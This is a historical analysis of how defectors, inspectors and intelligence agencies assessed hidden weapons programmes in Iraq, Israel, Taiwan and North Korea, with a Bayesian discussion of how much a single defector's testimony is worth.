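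Remote monitoring was more reliable, but only for equipment that UNSCOM already knew about. In 1995 UNSCOM's cameras recorded Iraqi staff making missile parts on machines they had been told to stop using, which were due to be destroyed. The cameras could not show that Iraq had lied about how many missiles it had destroyed in 1991.

The inspectors might eventually have found the rest on their own. UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council in December that without Iraq's admissions the work would have taken "considerable periods of time", because it would have had to rely on more inspections and on tracing purchases abroad. It did not say that it would have failed. That estimate assumes Iraq would have kept letting inspectors in, but Aziz had threatened to end cooperation within weeks.

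### Why Baghdad disclosed so much

Since 1991, Iraqi officials had repeatedly tried to work out how much the inspectors knew, then admitted to roughly that much and called the result complete. This method depended on being able to guess what the inspectors knew. Tucker observes that the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq was telling the inspectors what they had already found out.

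Kamel's departure made that guess impossible. On 10 August the White House (1995) described him and his brother, who left with him, as members of the regime's innermost circle. Iraq had to assume that he could describe any of the banned programmes, and it couldn't know what he would reveal or to whom. If it kept quiet and he talked, the inspectors would catch it lying again and the embargo would probably continue, whereas confessing first would at least let it claim credit for honesty. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) interpreted the withdrawn deadline and the invitation to Ekeus as an attempt by Baghdad "to cut its losses".

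This explanation is an inference from the order of events. On 4 August Iraq submitted a declaration that denied having biological weapons, and 13 days later it told Ekeus to disregard that declaration. Iraq had started to confess in July and might have continued anyway, but it is hard to see what else could have caused such a quick reversal.

Blaming Kamel also let the government change its story without admitting that it had lied. According to the letter of 13 August, Kamel had ordered technicians to hide information from the inspectors and from Aziz. But Iraqi officials later told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their most important documents, which the security services collected without giving receipts. That sounds more like government policy than a minister's private scheme. UNSCOM eventually concluded that Iraq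 had handed over only selected categories of documents at the farm and had kept others.

### Kamel's own testimony

Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on 22 August, five days after Iraq's admission and two days after the visit to the farm. The IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero, UNSCOM missile expert Nikita Smidovich and an interpreter from the Jordanian court also attended. Smidovich's notes of the three-hour conversation, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), show that Kamel mostly confirmed what his questioners already knew. When Ekeus asked whether there had been biological missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few. Ekeus suggested 25 and Kamel agreed, which is weak corroboration because Ekeus supplied the number.

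Hussein Kamel added that the Special Guards, an elite security force, were hiding two Russian missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. He also confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site it had refused to acknowledge, though Zifferero already knew about it.

Hussein Kamel's most important statement was that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But Iraq had kept blueprints, microfiches and moulds for missile parts so that it could resume production. In 2002 and 2003 American and British officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid weapons, but left out his claim that it had destroyed them.

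The claim deserved some weight because Kamel now opposed the regime and had no obvious reason to defend its record. It also matched what Iraq itself was saying. But he was not reliable on every point. He denied that Iraq had run a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb, although Iraq had just admitted to one. He said that the VX programme had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, but Iraqi documents showed that it had continued for two more years. He also said that Iraq had never flight-tested chemical warheads, and within weeks Iraq admitted to three such tests. He may have misremembered some of this, but he also had an interest in playing down programmes he had run.

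Kamel told Fischer in an interview, *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, that he had acted in his country's interests. He denied having met the CIA, but the magazine's sources contradicted him. According to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), he and his brother returned to Iraq in early 1996 after pleas from the family and assurances from Baghdad, and Saddam's security services killed them. *Hussein Kamil* (Woods, Palkki and Stout, 2012) quotes what the brothers' relative Ali Hassan al-Majid said of them on 23 February: "We have cut off the treacherous branch from our noble family tree."

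### The weapons nobody could count

The disclosures of 1995 gave inspectors far more to check. UNSCOM blew up the Al Hakam factory in June 1996. It dug up fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991, and laboratories found traces of decomposed nerve agent on them, including VX. Iraq had said those warheads had never held chemical agents. In July 1998 an inspection team found a document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so those bombs might be unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and had not returned it by January 1999.

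Iraq's main problem was that it had destroyed many of its weapons in secret, in breach of the Security Council's requirement that inspectors supervise their destruction. Even if Iraq was now telling the truth, it had got rid of the evidence that could have shown this. It said the order to destroy the biological weapons had been given orally, and none of its representatives could remember the exact date. Its count of biological bombs had also changed from 166 to 157.

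Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In its final report the following month, UNSCOM said it could not verify Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons left.

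## Iraq before 2003: defectors who were wrong

When the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American analysts lost both the teams on the ground and UNSCOM's surveillance flights. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) records that analysts could no longer tell whether activity at a vaccine plant had anything to do with weapons. Over the next four years they grew more certain that Iraq was making germ weapons, mainly because of what Iraqi exiles told them.

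In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb to find out what had gone wrong. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* concludes that all three judgements were false. About the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles that flew further than the United Nations allowed.

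### The engineer in Munich

The judgement about biological weapons depended largely on one man. According to *The CURVEBALL Affair* (Prados, 2007), Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer known to the Americans by the codename Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that fitted out lorries to produce germs, supposedly under cover of a scheme to improve crop yields. His account led the Americans to believe that Iraq had built seven mobile units and that one had started production as early as 1997.

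His story was plausible because Iraq had good reason to put laboratories on wheels while inspectors could enter any building, and UNSCOM had found Iraqi documents that discussed mobile fermenters.

The BND would not let American intelligence officers question him. It said he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. But he spoke to the Germans in English and Arabic. They wrote their reports in German, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated them into English. The DIA circulated almost 100 of these reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check who he was. Its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his reports detailed and technically sound, and treated this as evidence that he was honest.

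One American met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department official working with the CIA. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several colleagues, and in May 2000 the official visited him to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.

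Satellite images also contradicted him. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall blocked the route his lorries supposedly took through one of the sites. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

### The warnings that did not reach Powell

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a BND representative over lunch for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, writes in his memoir that the German later denied saying this and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

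E-mails from the time show that CIA officers had doubts about Curveball, regardless of what the German said at lunch. Drumheller's colleague Margaret Henoch wrote in December that the CIA knew very little about him and that he had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". She noticed that he had become less cooperative once he no longer needed help with resettlement. At a heated meeting on 19 December she argued against relying on him, but the CIA's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons defended him and won. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information.

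Before presenting the American case to the UN Security Council, Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at the CIA removing doubtful material from his speech. Drumheller says he warned both Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, about Curveball. Both deny it. The day before the speech, a CIA official wrote in an e-mail that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone gave the warning. On 5 February Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile plants and said other sources had corroborated the eyewitness's account.

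The commission could not establish exactly where the warnings stopped. It noticed that critics expressed their doubts more mildly in writing, and that the doubts weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. Drumheller also had not realised how much depended on Curveball and assumed the analysts had other evidence.

### One origin mistaken for several

The analysts had three other human sources on mobile laboratories, but each had supplied only one report. One was another asylum seeker, who retracted his report in October 2003. A second described fermenters on lorries and railway cars.

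The remaining source came from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The group's Washington representatives brought him to the DIA in February 2002. He described mobile research laboratories, rather than production plants, and said he did not know exactly what research went on in them. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it did not recall his report, and analysts started using it again in July. His claim reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice sat in on the preparations for the speech but did not realise that the material came from him.

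In December 2000, analysts attributed the claim about mobile plants to "a single source" and said they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they cited "multiple" sources. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where a series of short articles on one subject looked like mounting confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

A CIA memorandum also claimed that American contractors had built Curveball's design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, investigated and concluded that nobody had built anything, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Apparently there were only drawings, and drawings based on a witness's description cannot confirm that he saw what he described.

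The INC also supplied stories to the press. It arranged for The New York Times to interview Adnan Ihsan al-Haideri, an engineer who said he had visited 20 secret weapons sites. The newspaper published his account in December 2001, three days after he showed signs of deception in a CIA lie detector test, according to *John Hannah* in The American Conservative. The White House still used his claim in a background paper in September 2002. In a letter, the INC's Washington office listed 108 articles in leading Western media that it said contained information it had supplied.

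How much the INC contributed to the error is disputed. The CIA found no evidence that the INC had coached Curveball, and judged that INC sources had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall assessments. Chalabi called this a vindication. But the CIA's judgement covered only those assessments, and the INC also reached the public and politicians directly. In *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, Kerr describes an INC memorandum that named officials in the offices of the vice president and the defence secretary as recipients of its intelligence.

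### Inspections and interviews, November 2002 to March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. The IAEA again handled nuclear matters, and a new UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled the rest. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the inspectors withdrew in March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that his teams had searched for mobile biological weapons plants and found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. He did not declare Iraq free of weapons, because Iraq still could not account for everything it had made before 1991.

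The IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It also exposed as forgeries the documents behind American intelligence reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. Its staff saw at once that they were fake. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA could have examined the documents in October 2002 but left them unchecked for months.

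Inspectors made less progress with interviews. Security Council Resolution 1441 entitled them to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take the scientists and their families abroad for this purpose. Blix reported on 7 March that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Others wanted an official or a tape recorder in the room. Nobody had gone abroad for an interview by the time the war began.

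Scientists had reason to be afraid. A CIA message in January warned that the regime would kill Curveball's family in Iraq if it identified him, and a scientist who left with his wife and children would still have had other relatives at home. The security services could not know what a scientist had said in a private conversation, so one with nothing to reveal had almost as much to fear as one with secrets. The refusals were therefore weak evidence either way, but American officials took them as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

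### What the search found after the regime fell

The American-led invasion in March 2003 removed the government that had limited what inspectors could see and whom they could question. The Iraq Survey Group, the task force that then searched for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found no mobile germ plants. Two captured trailers, which the CIA had publicly presented as such plants in May 2003, were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group also judged that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

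American investigators also checked Curveball's background. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. He claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The BND finally let the CIA question him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the CIA withdrew all his reports.

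He admitted in 2011 that he had lied. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime", he told The Guardian, as quoted in Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*. The CIA thought he had lied to get permanent asylum. He said he already had asylum when the Germans approached him, but Henoch observed that he became less helpful after resettlement, which fits the CIA's explanation better.

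### How the two inquiries explained the error

The Silberman-Robb Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record of deception. The analysts' mistake was to let the suspicion harden until they required proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment. In one memorandum, CIA analysts cited UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches for mobile plants as an indication that Iraq had hidden them well. The commission blamed the errors on poor tradecraft and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

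It also attributed some errors to evidence that did not come from human sources. The judgement about chemical weapons relied mainly on satellite images of lorries at ammunition depots, and analysts wrongly thought the lorries were moving chemical munitions. Most agencies also thought that some aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges, although the tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors.

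Lord Butler chaired the Committee of Privy Counsellors that wrote the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). According to BBC News' *'Serious flaws' in Iraq intelligence* (2004), the review found that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had not checked its sources well enough and had sometimes relied on third-hand reports. MI6 later had to withdraw sources' reports that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

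### What one defector's word is worth

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a report should change someone's mind about a claim. The new odds that the claim is true equal the odds before the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a state has mobile germ laboratories. If the laboratories exist, there is a 30 per cent chance that a real insider will escape and describe them. An impostor might tell the same story whether or not they exist. The more likely an impostor is, the less a defector's account should raise the analysts' estimate.

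If lying brings no reward, the chance that an impostor comes forward might be 2 per cent. Analysts would then hear at least one such story 31 per cent of the time if the laboratories exist (1 − 0.7 × 0.98) and 2 per cent of the time if they do not. The ratio is nearly 16, so hearing such a story raises the probability that the laboratories exist from 20 to about 80 per cent.

A former DIA official who helped question about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany said most of what they offered was "garbage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Curveball Saga*. Now suppose that a good story can win asylum or help bring down a hated dictator, and that the chance of an impostor is 40 per cent. Analysts would hear the story 58 per cent of the time if the laboratories exist and 40 per cent if they do not. The ratio falls to 1.45, and hearing it raises the probability that the laboratories exist only to 27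 per cent.

The table shows what happens when each of several further pieces of evidence is added, on its own, to that 27 per cent.

| Further evidence | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99 more reports from the same man | 1 | 27% |
| A second exile who repeats what he heard from the first | 1 | 27% |
| A second exile with no link to the first, but the same reasons to lie | 1.45 | 34% |
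| Purchase records that would turn up 60% of the time if the laboratories exist and 5% if not | 12 | 81% |
| A search that would succeed 70% of the time if they exist, but finds nothing | 0.3 | 10% |

Corroboration helps most when a liar could not have arranged it. Satellite images confirmed that the buildings were where Curveball said, and analysts counted this in his favour. Henoch objected that the images proved only that Curveball had been there. An impostor who knew the area could have described the buildings just as well, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

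Analysts' prior confidence also matters. Those who were already 90 per cent sure would move to 93 per cent after the same weak report. They might feel that the defector had convinced them, although they had been almost as sure before they heard the report.

### Why not ignore defectors?

A government that rejected every exile with a motive to lie would have avoided Curveball, but it would also have lost the engineer who identified Iraq's calutrons in 1991, and probably Pasechnik and Alibek. The Silberman-Robb Commission notes that defectors helped reveal how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone before the 1991 war.

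Even in the example where defectors gain by lying, a report makes it slightly more likely that the laboratories exist and may give inspectors an address, which can justify a search but not a war. Inspectors photographed Iraq's calutron equipment in the same month that the engineer explained what it was. Curveball had been talking for three years by the time of Powell's speech, but no American intelligence officer had questioned him about the laboratories.

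American officials were also selective about which insiders they believed, and they ignored other denials besides Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. In 2002 the CIA sent Sawsan Alhaddad, an Iraqi-American doctor, to Iraq to question her brother, who had worked in the nuclear programme. According to a book described in AP's *Book: CIA ignored info Iraq had no WMD* (2006), her questions astonished him because the programme had been dead for a decade. His word alone could not have settled the matter, since a man living under Saddam might deny a weapons programme out of fear. But he had first-hand knowledge of the programme, and the IAEA's inspections soon supported his account.

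## Israel and Taiwan: two insiders in nuclear programmes

Unlike Curveball, whose lies helped make the case for a war, two insiders in the 1980s told the truth about nuclear weapons work in their own countries, with very different results. Israel jailed Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who went to a British newspaper in 1986, and kept its weapons. Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and nuclear engineer, had been informing the CIA about Taiwan's programme for years when he left for the United States in January 1988. By late March, Taiwan had shut down a reactor and stopped building a secret plutonium plant.

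Neither man raised the first suspicion. American officials had suspected Israel since 1960 and Taiwan since at least 1974.

### The visits to Dimona

Israel built its weapons complex at Dimona, in the Negev Desert, with French help. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which must be chemically separated from the spent fuel before it can be used in a bomb. Under a secret 1957 agreement, Israel got both a reactor and a separation plant. The reactor was hard to hide, but the separation plant extended six storeys underground, and very few people in Israel or France knew about it.

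American intelligence discovered Dimona late in 1960. A secret report from that December stated that the project included a separation plant. Burr and Cohen know of no other American intelligence report that was so definite (*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, 2024). For most of the 1960s, analysts assumed that Israel had no such plant and would need a new political decision to build one. It is still unclear why they lost sight of the earlier finding.

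President John F. Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists see the site. They visited eight times between 1961 and 1969, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), although the same historians had earlier counted nine visits. The scientists looked for a separation plant each time and never found it. In September 1963 the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, told senior ministers he was afraid the scientists would find it.

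Eshkol limited how closely the Americans could inspect Dimona. Before the visit of January 1965, the State Department asked for at least two days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. According to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021), Eshkol replied that the Americans must come as "invited guests" and not as inspectors, and Washington gave way. Three experts spent ten hours at Dimona on a Saturday, and their hosts ended the visit before they had seen inside every building. The experts still reported that there was "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme there.

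The American visitors also accepted the Israelis' claim that Dimona was a step towards civilian nuclear power, even though Israel had not approved a plan for nuclear power. Anonymous Israelis later told the journalist Seymour Hersh that staff had shown the visitors a fake control room.

In February 1967 several Israeli sources gave the US embassy a much more accurate account. They said that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor was running at full capacity, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau found some of this plausible and wanted the next visitors to look into it. The team that went in April reported that no such plant was "in existence or under construction". About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

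The released version of the bureau's memo is too heavily censored to show who the sources were or how they knew. Cohen and Burr could not establish whether the April team had heard the sources' claims. But the sources were right about the plant, unlike the scientists who went to look for it.

### What Washington believed by the 1970s

American officials changed their minds in 1968 and 1969 for reasons other than what the visitors found. The physicist Edward Teller, a CIA consultant, told a senior official there that he believed Israel had nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, he based this on his contacts among Israeli scientists and called it "conjecture", but his view influenced an intelligence estimate that reached the same conclusion.

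By 1974 the American intelligence agencies jointly believed that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. The US State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* gives their reasons: Israel had acquired large quantities of uranium, partly in secret, had done ambiguous work on enrichment, and had spent heavily on a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads.

This belief soon became public. In March 1976 CIA officials told an audience of about 150 people that Israel had 10 to 20 nuclear weapons ready for use, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *CIA Head Does Not Deny Report That Israel Has 10-20 Nuclear Weapons*. The New York Times reported the 1974 estimate on its front page in January 1978. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from about 1976 in which 62 per cent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb. In 1982 the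 French journalist Pierre Péan published an account of the separation plant and the French company that supplied it.

### Vanunu's evidence and how the newspaper checked it

Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, partly in the underground separation plant. He smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs on two consecutive nights in September 1985. The photographs include views of a control room and mock-ups of bomb components, according to *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021). He lost his job soon afterwards, when Dimona made about 180 workers redundant. Security officers had also begun to worry about his contacts with Arab students at the university where he was studying philosophy part-time.

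Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 and met Peter Hounam, a Sunday Times reporter, in Australia. According to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, he thought Israel's nuclear arsenal was dangerous and immoral, objected that the Israeli public had never approved it, and hoped that disclosure would help the peace process.

Wilson (2012) writes in *British journalism's greatest ever scoops* that the newspaper was anxious to avoid another embarrassment like the forged Hitler diaries of three years earlier. It questioned Vanunu for weeks and asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, to interview him and look for scientific flaws. In the United States, the former bomb designer Theodore Taylor studied the photographs and a transcript. Scientists from the British nuclear industry also examined the material, on condition that the newspaper did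 not name them.

These checks were much better than the ones American intelligence made on Curveball. An independent specialist questioned Vanunu in person about the process he claimed to have worked on, and Vanunu had photographs that an impostor could not easily have obtained. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy when Dimona was built, then supported Vanunu, telling the newspaper that the complex had always been meant for weapons and included an underground separation plant. Perrin knew this from the French side of the project, so his account did not depend on Vanunu's.

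The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (5 October 1986) reported that Dimona was making 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs, and had been making warheads for 20 years. Scientists consulted by the newspaper calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. The newspaper also reported that Israel had almost certainly begun to make thermonuclear weapons. Taylor said there should "no longer be any doubt" that Israel was a nuclear weapons state.

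Few specialists had doubted that Israel had a nuclear weapons programme before Vanunu's revelations. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* describes them as "not entirely new" and notes that they differed from earlier reports in having a source whom readers could identify. In 2005 an American committee called human sources the surest way to locate hidden weapons and used Vanunu as an example, in the National Academies chapter *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. He is an odd choice, because everyone interested in Israel's programme already knew where Dimona was. He added a detailed account of the work inside and a much higher figure for its output.

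### The dispute over forty kilograms

That figure is the weakest part of the story because Vanunu described the plant's output in more than one way, and his numbers do not agree. He said the plant turned plutonium into small metal "buttons", and he also remembered the flow rate and concentration of the plutonium solution at one stage of the process. The plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year.

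| What Vanunu described | Calculation | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine buttons a week, each of 130 grams | 9 × 130 g × 34.6 weeks | about 40 kg |
| Solution at the higher flow rate, 35 litres an hour | 0.175 g per litre × 35 × 24 hours × 242 days | about 36 kg |
| Solution at the standard flow rate, 20.9 litres an hour | 0.175 g per litre × 20.9 × 24 hours × 242 days | about 21 kg |

Barnaby thought the flow rates confirmed the newspaper's figure, but the rates come close to that figure only if the plant usually ran at the higher rate. Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, calculated that producing 36 kilograms a year would require a reactor of about 140 megawatts, whereas Dimona's official rating was 26. A more powerful reactor has to get rid of more heat, yet satellite images show no new cooling towers since the early 1970s.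 Israel could have improved the equipment inside the existing towers, so the images do not rule out an increase in power.

Ten years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin judged the 40-kilogram figure "most likely incorrect" and estimated production at about 20 kilograms. They suggest that some of the buttons contained plutonium from old weapons, which Israel was recasting for new designs. Vanunu could have counted the buttons correctly without knowing where the metal came from. Even for this lower figure, they assume that Israel had raised the reactor's power to about 86 megawatts and found a way to cool it.

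By their figures, Israel had produced about 390 kilograms by the end of 1986. At 5 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for 78 weapons, which is below the newspaper's range but several times the CIA's estimate of 10 to 20. Part of the gap with the CIA's estimate reflects another decade of production after the agency's briefing. Kristensen and Korda, in *Israeli nuclear forces*, put the arsenal at about 90 warheads in January 2024, though they mention that some analysts have suggested as many as 300. Vanunu still gave a high figure in a December 2005 interview quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Vanunu on Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (2006), where he claimed that Israel had more than 200.

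Vanunu also said that Dimona enriched uranium with centrifuges and lasers, but he had no access to the areas where this supposedly happened and could give no details. Israel was interested in both methods, but no public evidence confirms that it ran a production plant. Specialists now broadly accept what he reported from his own workplace.

### Vanunu's punishment

Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the article appeared and took him back to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission. Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that his treatment has made others who know about the programme reluctant to talk.

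Israel's prosecution of Vanunu made his story more credible, as Mirzayanov's arrest did for his in Russia, but Israel did not change its nuclear policy. It still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The Dimona reactor is not under international safeguards, and a satellite image from February 2021 showed steam rising from its cooling towers.

### Taiwan's promises in the 1970s

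In 1967 Taiwan's defence ministry drew up a plan to produce plutonium for weapons. Ta-you Wu, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek on science, opposed the plan and helped stop it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But the government continued with a smaller programme. American intelligence judged in 1974 that Taiwan was running this programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a nuclear device in about five years.

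In September 1976 the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not separate plutonium from spent fuel. Early in 1977 American specialists and an IAEA inspector checking on the work detected suspicious activities at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the programme. The State Department demanded that the institute concentrate on research useful for generating power, and Chiang agreed in April. In the late summer of 1978 an American team saw signs of a secret enrichment programme. Washington protested again, and Chiang declared that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons, as the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* records.

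Inspection therefore worked better in Taiwan than at Dimona. Inspectors noticed that something was wrong, and the United States acted on what they found, but this did not end the programme. According to the National Security Archive, Taiwan had not decided to build a bomb but wanted to be able to build one within a few months, before China or the United States could intervene. A state with that aim can pass off much of its preparation as ordinary research. In the late 1980s Taiwan again started to build a secret plant to separate plutonium.

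### Chang and the CIA

Chang was deputy director of the institute when the CIA recruited him in the early 1980s, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. He had a high salary and a privileged life. He saw much more of Taiwan's programme than Vanunu saw of Israel's, because he helped run the institute, while Vanunu had worked in parts of one complex.

Chang had given the CIA crucial information while still at his post, although accounts of the case usually call him a defector. By January 1988 that information was so specific that American officials thought Taiwanese intelligence could trace it to him, so they got him out. A company registered in the United States provided a work visa, and he received a new passport. He later told the Taipei Times, for *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, that he had flown from Kaohsiung to Seattle via Hong Kong while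 his wife travelled through Japan.

In March Taiwan's defence minister disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest. Ten days later the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), citing The New York Times, reported that American pressure had made Taiwan halt construction of the secret plant and shut down its largest civilian reactor. The institute's account describes that reactor as a research reactor. The United States then worked with the IAEA to have the weapons-related facilities dismantled, according to the Taipei Times (2017).

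It is uncertain how close Taiwan had come to a bomb. The Taipei Times (2000) reported that Hao Pei-tsun, who headed Taiwan's armed forces at the time, said in 2000 that researchers had simulated nuclear tests on a computer, and that he compared Taiwan's position with Israel's. But Israel had been separating plutonium for two decades, while Taiwan was still building its separation plant. Press accounts of a nearly finished programme may be right about the design work, but they probably overstate how soon Taiwan could have had enough plutonium.

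Chang's critics accuse him of betraying his country and leaving it weaker against a Chinese invasion. He denies this and says he informed the CIA because he thought it was "good for the people of Taiwan", according to NDTV's *Chang Hsein-Yi Almost Made Taiwan a Nuclear Power*. In his 1988 resignation letter, he listed the opposition Democratic Progressive Party as one of five reasons for leaving. Almost 30 years later he said this surprised him, because he had really feared that ambitious politicians of any party, including military strongmen, would get control of the weapons. Chang has an obvious interest in giving a patriotic explanation, but the letter suggests he was already worried about Taiwan's politics when he left.

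### Why only one programme ended

Chang's information went to the United States, the government best able to act on it. Taiwan relied on the United States for its security, and American analysts had predicted in 1974 that this would strongly influence its nuclear decisions. Washington could also show that Taiwan was breaking Chiang's earlier promises. Washington kept the dispute out of international forums, which probably made it easier for Taiwan to back down. Taiwan also only had to abandon an unfinished plant, whereas Israel would have had to give up weapons it had held for almost 20 years.

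Vanunu told the public, which had no leverage over Israel. The United States had leverage because it supplied Israel with advanced weapons, but it had decided years earlier not to use it. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, argued for using that leverage to restrain the Israeli nuclear programme. President Richard Nixon refused to make deliveries of Phantom fighter jets conditional on such restraint. He met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that September. No record of the meeting is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test or announce a weapon and that he stopped pressing her, according to the National Security Archive (2006). The White House then ended the visits to Dimona. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

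Vanunu would therefore probably have achieved no more by going to the CIA, because the American government already believed Israel had nuclear weapons and had agreed to tolerate them. The Israelis who spoke to the US embassy in 1967 had a better chance, since Washington was still trying to prevent an Israeli bomb, but the visiting scientists contradicted them within weeks.

Vanunu's disclosure might still have worked if Israeli voters had turned against the arsenal, but that was unlikely. In the same poll in which most Israelis said their country had the bomb, 77 per cent said it should get one if it did not already have one.

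## North Korea in 1992: a false declaration caught by measurement

The American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s never got to take their own measurements, but in 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors take samples at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. By July the results contradicted what North Korea had told them. The IAEA's public case did not depend on a defector or a change of government, which makes it probably the best argument for external verification. But the inspectors never found out how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

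### What satellites had already shown

American intelligence discovered a small reactor under construction at Yongbyon in the early or mid-1980s, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). David Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 under Soviet pressure. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

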